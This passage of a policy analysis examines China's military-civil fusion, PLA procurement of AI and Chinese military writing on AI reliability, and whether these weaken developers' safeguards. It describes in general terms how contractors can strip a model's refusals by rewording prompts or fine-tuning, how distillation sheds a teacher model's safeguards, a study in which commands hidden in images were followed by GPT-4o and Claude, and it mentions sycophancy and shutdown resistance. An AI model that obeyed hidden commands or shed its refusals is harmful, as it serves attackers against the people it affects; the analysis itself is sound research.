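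State shareholdings vary widely. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) gives the example of Hikvision, a surveillance company in which a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group holds 36 per cent. Government guidance funds usually give the state a less direct stake. The state contributes 20 to 30 per cent of a fund's fundraising target and attracts other investors, many of them state-owned companies and banks. The fund then buys shares in companies in favoured industries such as AI.

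Much of this money doesn't go where it was meant to. Luong cites a research firm's finding that many regions set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies. More than 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion have appeared since 2015, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion, but CNAS reports that some don't spend what they raise and may exaggerate how much they have. A state investor could use its stake to insist on more safety testing or to push for a PLA contract, but the stake alone doesn't show whether it has done either.

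Computing power may give the state more influence over a model developer than shares do, since a company can't train a large model without it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were helping leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. Such a developer would hesitate to offend the government. However, the committees present this support mainly as a way to undercut American prices and make foreign customers dependent on Chinese models, and neither aim requires changing a model's safeguards.

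Travel limits put pressure on individual researchers. State Council regulations require employees with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad and to report on their trips. For a period after they leave the job, their travel and employment are also restricted. AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek now reportedly need approval to go abroad, which suggests that officials have extended similar controls to people who may never have seen a classified document. These controls would make it harder for anyone who objected to military work to take a job overseas.

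### The dispute over how far the policy reaches

Much US government writing treats every Chinese technology company as at least a potential arm of the military. Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the armed forces "under penalty of law". *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), published by the US Marine Corps University, describes a "whole-of-society approach" that draws in civilian industries and universities. The chairmen of the two House committees write that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and their report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

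Kania and Laskai think this view mistakes the policy's goal for its result. They argue that Chinese leaders talk about fusion so much because the sluggish state-owned defence industry remains cut off from the commercial economy. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. According to The China Project's review, *China is the U.S.’s techno-security bogeyman*, Tai Ming Cheung also writes a good deal about the lack of fusion in *Innovate to Dominate*, a book that grew out of research funded by the US Defense Department.

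The sceptics have the stronger legal argument, but their figures are old, and they never claimed that military-civil fusion was harmless. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. Cheung now sees China preparing its whole economy for a possible war. In 2022, four officials with close ties to the defence industry joined the Politburo, more than ever before, and there is growing evidence that much of that industry is working at a wartime pace.

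The 2 per cent figure is also a poor guide to the leading model developers, because there are only a handful of them. CNAS itself lists several links between large technology companies and the military. Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a machine-reading contest that focused on uses in military intelligence and was directed by the Equipment Development Department. An Alibaba vice-president took part in a conference on military big data. Nothing in these cases suggests that the companies were forced to take part. They were willing to work with the armed forces when it suited them, even though CNAS thought that visible military ties could hurt their business abroad.

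Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Many American officials ask what Beijing could take from a company, which is probably almost anything. Kania and Laskai ask what usually happens, and find that incentives influence companies more than coercion does. Their question matters more for developer-level safeguards, because these depend on companies' ordinary decisions about staff, testing and release dates. If officials seized a finished model, the PLA could remove its refusals, but the public version would keep whatever safeguards it already had.

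### Can a developer refuse?

In peacetime, a developer can probably avoid working for the PLA if it does so quietly. No law clearly requires it to sell its models to the armed forces, it can decline to apply for clearance, and Chinese companies have a record of stalling officials they do not want to help.

Openly defying the state would be much riskier. CNAS writes that the military or government can get a company's technology through pressure outside the law, and that Chinese companies are less able than American ones to go to court or the press. So developers have some room to avoid military work but no dependable right to refuse it. A mobilisation order would leave them even less room.

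Chinese developers can keep a model from the public more easily than from the state. Z.ai briefly withheld GLM-5.3 from the public, and officials might welcome a longer delay. But if a laboratory decided that a model was too dangerous to release at all, its dangerous abilities could attract the intelligence services, and the law would give the laboratory little protection. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the PLA no longer needs the developer's permission to use the model.

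None of this establishes that the state has used its powers against a leading model developer. CNAS describes companies resisting civilian agencies but gives no example of a company refusing the PLA or of the PLA seizing a company's technology. Secrecy rules could hide either. Ordinary military purchases leave more of a public record.

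## What procurement records show about military suppliers and models

When a Chinese military unit wants to buy an AI system openly, it publishes a tender request describing what it needs, and companies and universities bid for the work. An award notice later names the winner and usually gives the price. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of these documents for three studies. The documents show who sells AI to the military, which models its units want, and whether buyers ask for proof that a system is safe.

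Public procurement records leave out every classified purchase. McFaul and colleagues point out that winning a public contract can also lead to work that the PLA offers by invitation only. A supplier's most important military business may therefore never appear in the records. If a leading model developer gave the PLA something secret, such as an unreleased model, the records probably wouldn't show it. They are much better evidence about small contractors and everyday software.

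### Many small vendors and a few big state firms

McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They identified relevant notices using keywords and an OpenAI model, and a person decided when the two methods disagreed. They defined AI broadly, including drones, servers, data labelling and virtual-reality training as well as language models, but excluding medical systems. They found 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least twice, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to the parent organisation.

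| Type of repeat winner | Number | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Share of disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors, the suppliers that report no state ownership, won by far the most contracts, but state-owned firms took most of the money. The contract count for state-owned firms is an estimate based on the study's averages. A Nanjing institute belonging to China Electronics Technology Group won $5.1 million for a single data system, while PIESAT, one of the most successful vendors, got $572,622 for a system to analyse large data sets. People can cite the study for or against the claim that private firms dominate the PLA's AI purchases,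 depending on whether they count contracts or money.

The state firms' lead in contract value is less certain than it appears in the table. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and the table covers only repeat winners. Organisations that won once received about $148 million of the $535.5 million in disclosed contracts, and the researchers did not sort them by type. If all of them were nontraditional vendors, which is unlikely, such vendors' share of the total would be 47 per cent, slightly more than the state firms' 45 per cent.

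More than half of the state firms' money went to research institutes inside the big defence groups. These institutes build products such as drone control systems and command software, and their engineers and military customers decide how to test those products. A commercial developer's safeguards matter there only if an institute builds on that developer's model.

Purchases are growing. Because a set of notices from early 2023 is missing, the researchers compared only May to December of each year. They counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, which they call a 16 per cent increase, although the counts imply 20 per cent. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 per cent.

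Suppliers labeled "nontraditional" can still have close ties to the state. One example is Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute and had helped design the J-10 fighter, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. Tengden sold the Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. McFaul and colleagues present the company as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion.

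Small private suppliers were common before the current boom in language models. In 2021 CSET published a study of 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 with 273 suppliers. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent were subject to American export controls or sanctions. The study estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, at least three times the two-year total disclosed in the later award notices. The studies used different samples and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that published prices cover a small part of the spending. The 2020 contracts also make the newer vendors look less like a sudden product of Xi's recent reforms. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion policy caused the pattern they found.

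### Few signs of the leading model developers

McFaul and colleagues name no leading model developer among the winners they discuss. They don't publish a complete list of the 1,560 winners, so Alibaba or Baidu could have won a contract or two without being mentioned. But the typical vendor is very different from those companies. At least 208 of the 243 vendors had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders commit to invest. Only five repeat winners of any kind were headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based.

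The closest case is iFlytek's former subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, whose 20 contracts included one for speech translation and another for decision-support software. A leading developer could work through a similar affiliate. The researchers traced ownership mainly through companies' own websites, so they would count an affiliate that did not disclose its parent as a separate company.

The Georgetown study's award data also end too early to show whether demand for Chinese language models later pushed a developer into direct military sales. The notices stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and military demand for DeepSeek rose sharply in 2025.

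Large developers also have a financial reason to avoid military work. An average vendor contract of $170,048 would add little to the revenue of Alibaba or Tencent, and visible military business could drive away foreign customers. A 200-person contractor has more to gain. McFaul and colleagues write that registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies and a better reputation, and that follow-up contracts may earn higher margins than civilian sales.

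### What military units want to buy

Tender requests give more detail than award notices about what a system must do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance, communications and cyber operations. It found no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small, and many contractors had only three to six months to deliver.

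Some units wanted software to help commanders make decisions. One asked for a system to predict how world events would develop, and another planned to combine several "large foundation models" to process news, images, speech and code. A third unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA has a particular reason to buy such tools because it regards its own officers' judgment as a weakness.

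Other requests indicate that some military buyers want help with tasks that a public chatbot's developer might train it to refuse. One unit wanted to collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. Another asked for a platform to practise social engineering, which means using psychological tricks to get people to reveal secrets. Many of these systems would use specialised software, so the requests don't show that units planned to use a general-purpose model from a leading developer.

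Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such sensitive plans to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. The low budgets and short deadlines suggest that the projects are experiments, and buyers may expect many of them to fail. The researchers don't know which requests led to working systems or how well any system performed. The original documents are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, the study does not identify the requests it quotes, so other researchers would have to ask CSET for the evidence.

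Counts of requests also depend heavily on definitions. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the data company Datenna searched for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence" and found 1,617 tenders since 2020. CSET's broader search found more than five times as many requests from just two years. Some of CSET's documents are early notices of intent to buy, so one project might appear more than once.

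Many requests require a bidder to have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues criticise the rule for shutting out innovative newcomers. They say not every request includes it, since some units asked for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. But DeepSeek need not be the bidder, because an older IT contractor could satisfy the rule and install DeepSeek's model.

### Requests that name Chinese models

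The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published more recent examples of procurement notices in November 2026. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of them.

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for an office network, which the unit could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
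| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Tools for developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Local software to write and check medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A training range for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" of computer systems | DeepSeek |

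The May notice was a request for comments, a step before a purchase. None of the notices proves that a unit used a model, and according to IANS the committees cited no real operation involving DeepSeek.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) came from an investigation by two committees, both chaired by Republicans. Its press release is headlined "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The chairmen want to bar those models from federal contract work, so they had good reason to choose the most alarming notices. The report's examples therefore can't show how often the PLA names a commercial model or how often it asks for something else.

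The notices are still fairly credible as evidence of what some units wanted. They have dates and specific requirements, and other researchers independently found similar requests, including the Anhui cyber-training tender of March 2025 and the requests for DeepSeek models reported by Probasco and colleagues. Someone inventing notices to frighten American readers would also probably not choose medical records as a subject.

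For developers, the most important detail may be that a hospital willing to accept either DeepSeek or Qwen doesn't depend on either company. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, the hospital could choose Qwen or keep using an older DeepSeek model. The unit behind the May notice wanted four model families available on the same network. If one developer turned the PLA away, it would make little difference to such buyers as long as its competitors kept publishing good models.

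### How a model reaches a unit without its developer

Suppose an integrator wins the contract for the cyber training range. Its engineers download a version of DeepSeek's model that will fit on the unit's servers. They bring the files in on an approved storage device because a secure military network has no internet connection. They then connect the model to a simulated computer network, where trainees can practise attacks.

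The model may then refuse to write some of the attack code, in which case the engineers can reword its instructions or train it further on examples in which it complies. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That would be a minor expense in most of these contracts. Once the system does what the unit asked for, the engineers demonstrate it, the unit accepts it, and the integrator gets paid.

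DeepSeek has no part in this. Nobody has to tell the company if the altered model develops a dangerous fault. If DeepSeek discovers a fault in the original and publishes a corrected version, the unit keeps running the old one until somebody brings in the new files.

American companies use Chinese models in much the same way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, IANS reports. A PLA unit could also run a model without paying its developer or signing a commercial agreement.

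Even closed models can be used in military research without their makers' cooperation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defence purposes. Few people would conclude from this that either company works for the PLA, and the same caution should apply when a DeepSeek model is found on a military server.

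The integrator has closer ties to the state than this route suggests. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* argues that American chip controls have made contractors more dependent on Huawei's processors and on computing power that the Chinese government controls. Such a firm can show that it is politically reliable by winning military contracts. State pressure may therefore affect integrators more than the developers whose models they install, which would leave the developers' safety teams largely unaffected.

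An integrator can't download a closed or withheld model, and it might struggle to run a very large model efficiently without the developer's help. A PLA unit that wanted such a model or help would have to approach the developer.

### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees concluded from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau and Zhipu had a line of contact, IANS reports.

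In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means that information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the corroboration needed for greater certainty. The committees may have used the phrase this way. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, notes that their report has a classified annex and that the investigation drew partly on classified briefings. Outsiders cannot see any evidence in that annex. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and IANS's article includes no reply from Zhipu.

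The latest visit took place in August, the same month that the company, under its newer name Z.ai, held back GLM-5.3's weights. Nothing public connects the visit with the delay, and the timing could easily be a coincidence, though a cyber-espionage bureau would have had an obvious interest in a model that good at hacking, particularly before anyone else could download it.

The officers may have had a less alarming reason to visit, such as getting technical help, since the military had been looking for a way to run GLM models on an office network since at least October 2024. They could also have come to warn Zhipu about the risks of releasing a powerful hacking tool. If Zhipu gave the bureau early access, or a version that didn't refuse requests, that would be serious evidence that military ties weaken safeguards, but helping with office tasks such as summarising documents would have little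 bearing on the safety of its public models.

The visits are still the best reason in these records to doubt that the PLA deals only with integrators. They involve a leading developer and a military unit whose work could benefit from the abilities that worry developers most. The claim needs confirmation from someone with sources other than the committees', or a public account from Zhipu of who visited and why.

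### Whether buyers ask for proof of safety

The tender requests contain some demanding performance standards. One unit wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. Another wanted up to 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face turned 60 degrees to the side. A request for a deepfake detector required four detection models and three sets of test data, and one for a battlefield network specified "high reliability" communications. A contractor would have to do real testing to meet these requirements.

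All of these requirements concern whether the product performs its task. Probasco and colleagues describe no request about whether a language model would help the wrong person, behave differently when unobserved or resist being shut down, and none requiring a person to approve a system's decisions. CSET's search terms included "human in the loop", "explainability" and "traceability", so its researchers would probably have found requests that used those words. But they were studying military capabilities and may not have thought such a clause worth reporting.

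The PLA pays for some research on reliability. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying the results. McFaul and colleagues think the work was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones, which could help test whether a drone's targeting system is easy to fool. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm.

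These contracts are evidence that the PLA cares whether its AI works, but the work they fund is separate from that of commercial developers' safety teams. A university that tests a drone's targeting system has no reason to send its findings to Alibaba, and secrecy rules might prevent it. Techniques from this research could eventually reach commercial developers through published papers or former students, but the procurement records can't show whether that has happened.

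Short deadlines could discourage careful testing. An integrator with three months to adapt a model, connect it to military software and demonstrate it will be tempted to test only what the customer has specified. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who reported that their DeepSeek-based system needed only 48 seconds to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios. By their estimate, human planners would need 48 hours. A commander would also need to know how many of the assessments were right, which these figures don't show.

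Fast experiments aren't necessarily reckless, though. A unit may buy a cheap prototype to find out whether an idea works, then require much more evidence before using it in an operation. The military quality standard may also impose tests that aren't in the tender. A supplier may therefore have to prove more than the public request shows.

Test results matter to developer-level safeguards only if the demand for them reaches the developer. The evidence is fairly consistent that buyers ask the contractor about the finished system. In the requests and contracts covered by these studies, no buyer asks a leading model developer for safety results or asks one to remove a model's refusals. The second test therefore favours the view that integration changes little, at least for ordinary purchases. The short deadlines somewhat support the view that military demand rewards speed over caution, but they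 put pressure on the contractor first.

The arrangement leaves the PLA dependent on what contractors tell it. On 8 February 2026, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department announced that Shanxi 100 Trust, the IT company in China's coal belt, had submitted falsified materials in a bid. The department banned the company from procurement in every branch of the armed forces for a year. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid.

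*The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* reports that 100 Trust had clearance for classified projects and significant contracts with a state aerospace group, and that the company said Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. The article treats the case as evidence that contractors exaggerate their abilities because demand has outgrown the supply of competent firms. That is plausible, but the reported penalty doesn't show what 100 Trust falsified. It could have been a technical claim, a financial record or a list of previous customers. The company may also have sold the PLA mostly hardware, so the case doesn't establish that anyone lied about a model's safety.

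The case shows that clearance and political favour didn't guarantee an honest bid. The PLA caught the bidder and punished it across all branches, even while a purge was removing many of the officers who had overseen procurement. According to the article, such falsification is common in military bidding. If a contractor exaggerated how well it had tested an adapted model, the original developer would probably not know that the contract existed, and so could not correct the claim.

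## What Chinese military writing shows about AI reliability

Chinese military researchers have written at length about how AI systems fail. If the military turned their concerns into requirements for the companies that train the models, military-civil fusion would strengthen those companies' safeguards. The military has good reason to want proof that a system works if it can't rely on its contractors' word. CSET studied 58 of the researchers' articles from 2016 to 2020, partly because critics could dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". The researchers write mainly for other Chinese specialists, so they have less reason than officials to impress foreigners.

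Two later studies are broader. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese articles on AI and future warfare from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote only 20 of the 59, and most of the rest came from the arms industry and civilian universities. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, examined more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025.

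### What the authors fear will go wrong

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data on which to train AI. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Wang and colleagues found that the shortage still troubled researchers in 2025, especially for underwater operations and air combat. Many researchers want to fill the gap with simulated data, but simulations include only the enemy tricks that their programmers thought of.

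Many of the Chinese military writers Bresnick studied also worry that nobody can explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. An officer might therefore ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. One article warned of the risks of using such systems in nuclear command or early warning.

An enemy could exploit these weaknesses by corrupting the training data or by feeding the system fake signals, maps and videos. Two PLA writers quoted by Wang and colleagues predicted that AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" without lifting it. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Sunny Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of deception at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close military links. Researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude reportedly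 followed them. Cheung presents the work as research into attacking Western models, but the findings would also matter to an army planning to use similar models itself.

AI can also mislead its users even without enemy interference. Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at a state aircraft design institute, warned that language models can generate false figures for an aircraft's payload or combat radius, according to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. An air-defence planner who trusted a false radius might leave a base unprotected. PLA writers also fear "information cocoons", in which officers see only the options an AI system selects.

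A more recent worry is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports on an article about it in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The article calls sycophancy a "severe threat" and attributes it to training on human feedback. A commander who already favours an attack could ask a model for an assessment and get back a polished version of the same opinion.

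### Reliable for whom?

Sycophancy is probably the best example of a military concern that could lead to safer civilian AI. It arises when the developer trains the model, so a contractor who receives the finished model would struggle to remove it. A developer that reduced sycophancy for the PLA could use the same methods in its public chatbot. Work to reduce invented facts and resist hidden commands could also help civilian users, since criminals can hide commands in documents as easily as an enemy can hide them in photographs.

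But a system that reliably does what a soldier wants isn't necessarily safe. A safe system also avoids harming other people, sometimes against the user's wishes. A commander could reasonably call a targeting system dependable if it recognises vehicles almost perfectly, ignores decoys and explains each identification. If the commander orders a strike on ambulances, that accuracy makes the crime easier to carry out.

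| Model behaviour | What a commander would probably want | What that would mean for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts | A fix | Civilian users could get more accurate answers |
| Agrees with a user's mistakes | A fix | Civilian users could get more honest advice |
| Mistakes civilians for soldiers | A fix, at least when it wastes weapons or causes political trouble | Fewer accidental deaths |
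| Refuses to write attack code | Removal of the refusal | More danger for the people attacked, and for others if the altered model leaks |
| Helps a stranger plan a cyberattack | Little interest, if only soldiers can use the military copy | No improvement in the public model |
| Resists being shut down | A fix, if anyone thinks to test for it | Everyone would benefit |

Some Chinese military authors in Bresnick's sample note that AI can't tell combatants from non-combatants, and others fear that it will fire on friendly troops. They attribute these dangers mainly to untrustworthy systems, which leaves out the possibility that a commander will deliberately choose the wrong target.

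The studies differ on how much attention the PLA gives to larger dangers. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain, and one warned that humans might not be able to fully control AI systems. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, weapons of mass destruction or uncontrolled AI in their newer sample.

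PLA researchers may still be worried, however. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would naturally turn up people concerned about escalation. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose authors have less reason to discuss escalation. Wang and colleagues also point out that PLA researchers may discuss sensitive risks in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts.

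Wang and colleagues also found no article specifically about making military AI politically reliable. This is surprising, because China's civilian authorities have written many rules about politically acceptable output. The PLA may assume that any model it gets already complies with those rules. If so, it's relying on the developer's civilian safeguards, at least for political reliability.

### Who has the last word

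The PLA's best-known assurance about military AI is that a human commander will make the final decision, and Chinese defence officials tell foreigners the same. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, checked how often this assurance appears in PLA Daily. Keyword searches narrowed more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 to about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control.

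The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. An article from the end of 2024, which The Week (2025) reported, added that AI lacks self-awareness and should remain a tool.

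Lim thinks Xi Jinping is putting this promise under strain. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remain on the commission. Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* also finds that only one of the six generals appointed in 2022 remains.

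Xi is also pressing the armed forces to modernise faster. In March 2025 he told military delegates to "accelerate" the development of new kinds of combat power, which one general present linked to AI and big data. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu fell out with him over the pace of modernisation, although Lim considers the reasons for their removal uncertain.

The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or making their own operational decisions. Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI can make up for such weaknesses, but found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders' judgment. Still, an inexperienced commander could formally keep the final say while approving nearly everything the AI recommended.

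Purges could also make the information that AI systems receive less reliable. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that everything is going well. A decision-support system fed those reports would treat an unprepared brigade as ready for battle. Lim points out that systems using mainly sensor data, such as submarine trackers, are much less exposed to this problem.

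PLA Daily's writers often discuss parts of this problem. Lim found some 340 articles connecting AI with data quality or management, and references to fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But no article connected the pressure to misreport created by the purges with the quality of the data reaching military AI. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that officers falsify reports. An editor at the commission's own newspaper could hardly publish an article blaming Xi for the falsification, and Lim accepts that the silence isn't evidence of what officers privately understand.

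The argument about data is stronger than the argument that Xi wants machines to replace his generals. The purges and the purchases of decision software have happened at the same time, but armies with full command staffs also buy such software. Lim's figures measure how often certain phrases appear, not how much authority any real system has. If Lim is right about the false reports, though, even a model that its developer had tested carefully would give bad advice when users entered false information.

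### Systems trained on American models

The Chinese researchers who trained defence systems on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Companies worldwide use the technique to make cheaper models, with or without the consent of the teacher's owner.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, including over 60 papers that Sunny Cheung had analysed for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted to summarise sensitive software code but couldn't safely send classified material to an outside company. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise some code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could summarise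 code inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as working in military intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force.

Researchers at North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier. They suggested using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their model's performance.

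Other projects in the review are closer to combat. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences put a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. AsiaOne's account does not say that an American company made the original model in either case.

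Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards. This can happen because the student model learns from teacher outputs that its trainers choose. If every example is a piece of code followed by a helpful summary, the examples contain none of the teacher's refusals. The student may keep some refusals from its own earlier training, but learning one of the teacher's skills doesn't by itself give it the teacher's refusals. The teacher's developer might notice suspicious requests, but only while the researchers are collecting the outputs.

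How much this matters depends on the skill. A program that summarises code poses little danger even if it never refuses a request, but one that has learned to find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage. Unit 96941's researchers compared the accuracy, completeness and concision of the two models' summaries and found no significant differences. Those measures are sensible for a military user, but a student model could score well on all of them without any of the teacher's safeguards.

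The papers are a poor guide to how widespread the practice is today. Cheung estimates that one or two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so many of the studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have good reason not to disclose breaking an American company's terms of use. Still, Chinese developers would have the same difficulty with their own closed models. The PLA can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights or the developer's cooperation, if its researchers can get enough outputs.

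### How the PLA tests AI before accepting it

China has general rules for testing military equipment. Grevatt reports in *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* that Xi signed regulations in February 2022 covering performance tests, combat trials and assessments of equipment already in service. The regulations' 56 articles are "fully focused on preparing for wars" and are meant to reflect the PLA's growing use of intelligent systems. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told Chan of the South China Morning Post that the regulations' main purpose was to give the PLA the final say over the weapons it uses.

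This gives the armed forces the authority to reject an unreliable AI system, but public accounts of the regulations don't explain what a system must do to pass. They mention no required error rate for a language model and no test of whether it resists shutdown. Detailed requirements may well exist in secret. The PLA also hadn't published official guidance on how AI fits into its plans for future warfare when Bresnick's study appeared in 2024.

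Chinese specialists have complained for years about the lack of technical standards. *Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry* (Xu 2020), a paper from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, proposed a framework for writing them. Several of the writers Bresnick studied wanted common standards for testing intelligent weapons. Others pointed out that nobody can test a weapon in every situation it might face, and that trials are expensive and can be dangerous.

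In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, published a standard titled *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems*. It then published *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*, which covers verifying how unmanned systems work together, and in November *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. Companies normally adopt association standards like these voluntarily. The PLA could make them compulsory by writing them into its contracts, but their publication doesn't show that it has.

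Several scholars in Bresnick's sample want everyone involved in an intelligent weapon, from component makers to end users, to test their own part before anyone connects the parts. If the PLA applied this to language models, Alibaba or DeepSeek might have to supply test results. But a contractor that downloaded a model could run the tests itself, without involving the developer.

Soldiers find some equipment faults only after delivery. In April 2026 PLA Daily described a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army working late to solve coordination problems between crewed and uncrewed mine-clearing equipment. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* treats the story as a sign of wider trouble with how the PLA tests, buys and deploys equipment. The story also shows an officer making an effort to find faults, and the army's own newspaper presenting that as good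 conduct.

### What journals can reveal about practice

Journal authors may know little about the systems the PLA uses. Many of those Bresnick cites don't work for the armed forces, and those who know about secret projects can't write about them. Censorship could remove some complaints, while researchers who want money to fix a problem have a reason to emphasise it. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counts recommendations for future work as evidence of present weaknesses. That is sensible, but a researcher might recommend better testing without knowing of any particular failure.

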